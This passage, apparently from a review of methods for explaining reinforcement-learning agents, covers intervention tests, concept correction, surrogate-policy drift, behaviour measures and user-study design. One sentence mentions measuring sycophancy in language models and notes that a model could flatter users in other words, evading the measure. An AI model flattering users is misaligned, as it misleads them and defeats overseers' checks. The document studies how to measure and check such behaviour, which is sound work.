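| The robot went to charge because the battery fell below 15% | Feed it a reading of 16%, then 14%, in the same place | It switches to Charge only at 14% | It chooses the same subtask both times |

The test in the first row changes the scene rather than the weight because, if the software computes the robot's speed as a weighted sum, the effect of changing a weight follows from arithmetic. Setting the "give way" weight to zero and rescaling the others to 0.75 and 0.25 must give 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 metres per second. That result would confirm that the programmers implemented the sum correctly, but not that the weight responds to people. Where two behaviours recommend the same action, as two of the investment agents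 did, shifting weight between them changes nothing, which shows that the split is arbitrary.

The test in the second row needs to be compared with setting an unrelated concept to zero. If that also stops the braking, the planner may just react badly to any unusual input. The test in the third row would detect a state machine that has merged different situations into one state, because the same reading in that state could then lead to different subtasks.

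A true explanation can still produce a negative result. If the robot would have slowed for a closed door anyway, removing the person won't change its speed, even if the person contributed to the decision. To detect that contribution, the researchers would have to open the door as well.

A natural intervention on a concept model is to correct a wrong concept. Espinosa Zarlenga treats this as a test of whether a model uses its concepts properly, because true concepts should lead to better answers. In the wet-road example, however, correcting "close to cyclist" from 0.20 to its true value of 0 makes the driving worse. The result changes from +1 to −1, and the car no longer slows down in the wet.

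Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, found that this is common. They trained models to recognise bird species from 50 named concepts plus some unnamed information, using the training that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, which rewards correct answers once all the concepts have their true values. They then corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections.

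They attribute this partly to combinations that the model never met in training. A corrected concept sits next to uncorrected ones, and next to unnamed information that still reflects the old value. Their remedy adds a penalty during training whenever one more correction makes the answer worse:

penalty = max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, while accuracy barely changed (78.1% against 78.2%). The harm also shrank, with the largest rise in the loss during the corrections falling from an average of 0.0054 to 0.0004. But about half the orders still did some harm at some stage, and this matters because a driver or engineer will rarely correct 50 concepts and is more likely to correct one or two.

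The experiment also affects how to interpret a failed intervention. If correcting a concept's score makes the action worse, the model uses that score, but as a signal for something other than what the concept's name describes.

### Does a surrogate stay close over a whole run?

If its errors are independent, a surrogate that agrees with the original policy on 99% of steps has only about a 37% chance of matching it for 100 steps in a row.

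If the surrogate is used only to explain the original policy's actions, each disagreement between them invalidates one explanation. If it replaces that policy, or people use it to predict what the agent will do over the next minute, an error also changes the actions or predictions that follow.

If the surrogate for the delivery robot turns slightly late, it may end up next to a wall, where the original never drove. The fitting data contain no such state, so the 99% figure doesn't apply there, and another error becomes more likely. Vincze and colleagues cite this drift as a reason to build readable policies directly instead of approximating black-box ones.

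In the worst case, the surrogate never recovers from its first error. With a 1% chance of error per step, it would spend an average of 37 steps off course in a 100-step run and 114 in a 200-step run. If it recovered at once, the averages would be 1 and 2. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no learning method can avoid a loss that grows with the square of the run's length, even if the learner can ask the expert what to do during its own runs.

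Compounding errors can be worse when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can grow exponentially even when the system being controlled is stable. For example, a deviation of 1 millimetre that grows by 5% per step reaches about 13 centimetres after 100 steps. The paper gives preliminary evidence that more complex policies may avoid the problem, but people choose surrogates for their simplicity. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding errors as milder for discrete actions, where a different training loss may be enough to stop errors from growing with the length of the run.

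Better data can help in both cases. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) fits its decision trees with DAgger (2011). The tree controls the agent for a while, the researchers record the action the original policy would have taken in each state the tree reached, and they refit the tree with these examples added. Collecting such examples is easier for a surrogate than for a robot that imitates a person, because the researchers can run the original policy on any number of states.

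Per-step agreement also needs a baseline. In *ReShap* (2026), the recordings of one agent in two Atari games contained fewer than two distinct actions. A surrogate that always chose the same action as in those recordings would match them perfectly without explaining when the agent would act differently.

Success over a whole run is a useful second measure, but a replacement policy can succeed by behaving differently from the original. The decision tree that replaced the pole-balancing network in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* kept the pole up in all 50 test runs of 1,000 steps, but it swung the pole in a way the network never did. A fair test would start both policies from the same states, let each control its own run, and report when their paths diverge and how the runs end.

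### Can anyone measure the behaviour?

A claim such as "this car tailgates" can't be tested until somebody defines tailgating. Rachum and colleagues define a behaviour as a function that assigns a number to a policy. They say a behaviour should consist of actions, recur across episodes, come in degrees, and apply only in certain situations. Recurrence matters because each action can look unremarkable on its own. For example, if a music service plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of all requests, the pattern needs explaining even though no single choice of the song does.

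For tailgating, they collect observations in which the car is close to the vehicle ahead and compute

m = average of (1 − probability of "slower")

If the policy would slow down with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three such observations, m is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.4. The observations stay fixed, so researchers can compare two policies, or one policy before and after an intervention, without driving the car again.

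A measure can easily fail to capture the behaviour it is named after. In the researchers' driving simulator, where the car can also change lanes, a policy that always pulls out to overtake gets the formula's maximum tailgating score of 1 because it never chooses "slower", even though it never follows closely for long. Their example measure of sycophancy in language models is the probability of the phrase "You're right to push back", but a model could avoid that phrase and still flatter the user in other words. As with prototypes, people need to look at cases with high and low scores and judge whether the name fits.

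A comparison between two observations is often more informative. For the delivery robot, one could use

m = P(slow | person, dull floor) − P(slow | no person, shiny floor)

A value near 1 supports the name "give way to a person", and a value near −1 means that the robot is slowing because of the floor.

Rachum and colleagues also built a measure of collision-prone driving from six hand-picked moments, each of which led to a crash two steps later. They acknowledge that choosing the observations is hard. A measure of overtaking based on a car 20 metres ahead can miss a policy that pulls out at 10 metres. Another policy may never get into the chosen situation, so its probabilities there can be arbitrary. Overtaking also takes several actions in sequence, which a single moment can't capture. With subtasks, the measure must specify the subtask as well as the observation, because the delivery robot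 beside its charger acts differently in Charge and Deliver.

### What a user study needs

Researchers should ask people to predict what the agent will do, then check the answers against what it actually does. *ReShap* based the four questions in its human study on a decision tree and sets of input values. Such questions can show that people can read a tree, but if the tree is a surrogate for the agent, they don't show that people can predict what the agent will do.

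The explanation must not reveal the answer, as the class numbers did in Davoodi and colleagues' third experiment. If a display shows "brake" and the question is whether the car brakes, participants can answer correctly just by reading the display. They could instead see the explanation for one moment in the drive and predict the action in a changed version of that scene, for example with a cyclist removed.

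Davoodi and colleagues' precautions against careless answers are worth copying. Participants had to answer all seven items on a qualifying test correctly, and two of every ten items in the similarity experiments had known answers. Some versions let people choose "both" or "none", so they didn't have to pick one of two bad explanations.

The most important addition is a group that receives a plausible but false explanation. This group should see the same scenes as at least two others, one given the true explanation and one given none. Researchers can create a false explanation by taking a scene in which the car braked for a stopped vehicle while a cyclist was also visible, and showing the display from another scene in which it braked for a cyclist. People outside these groups should first confirm that the true and false explanations seem equally convincing.

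If the group with true explanations predicts better than both other groups, the content of the explanations helps. If true and false explanations help equally, the benefit must come from something else, such as closer attention to the road. If people with false explanations predict worse but feel just as confident, they can't detect a wrong explanation by themselves, so explanations have to be checked for accuracy before anyone sees them.

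Such a study needs only about 350 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% correct predictions. With 20 scenes per person, that is 18 people per group, though in practice it takes more because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Some scenes should show the agent failing, and participants should be able to take control. Researchers can then count how often people given each kind of explanation step in when they need to, and how often they interrupt an agent that was about to do the right thing.
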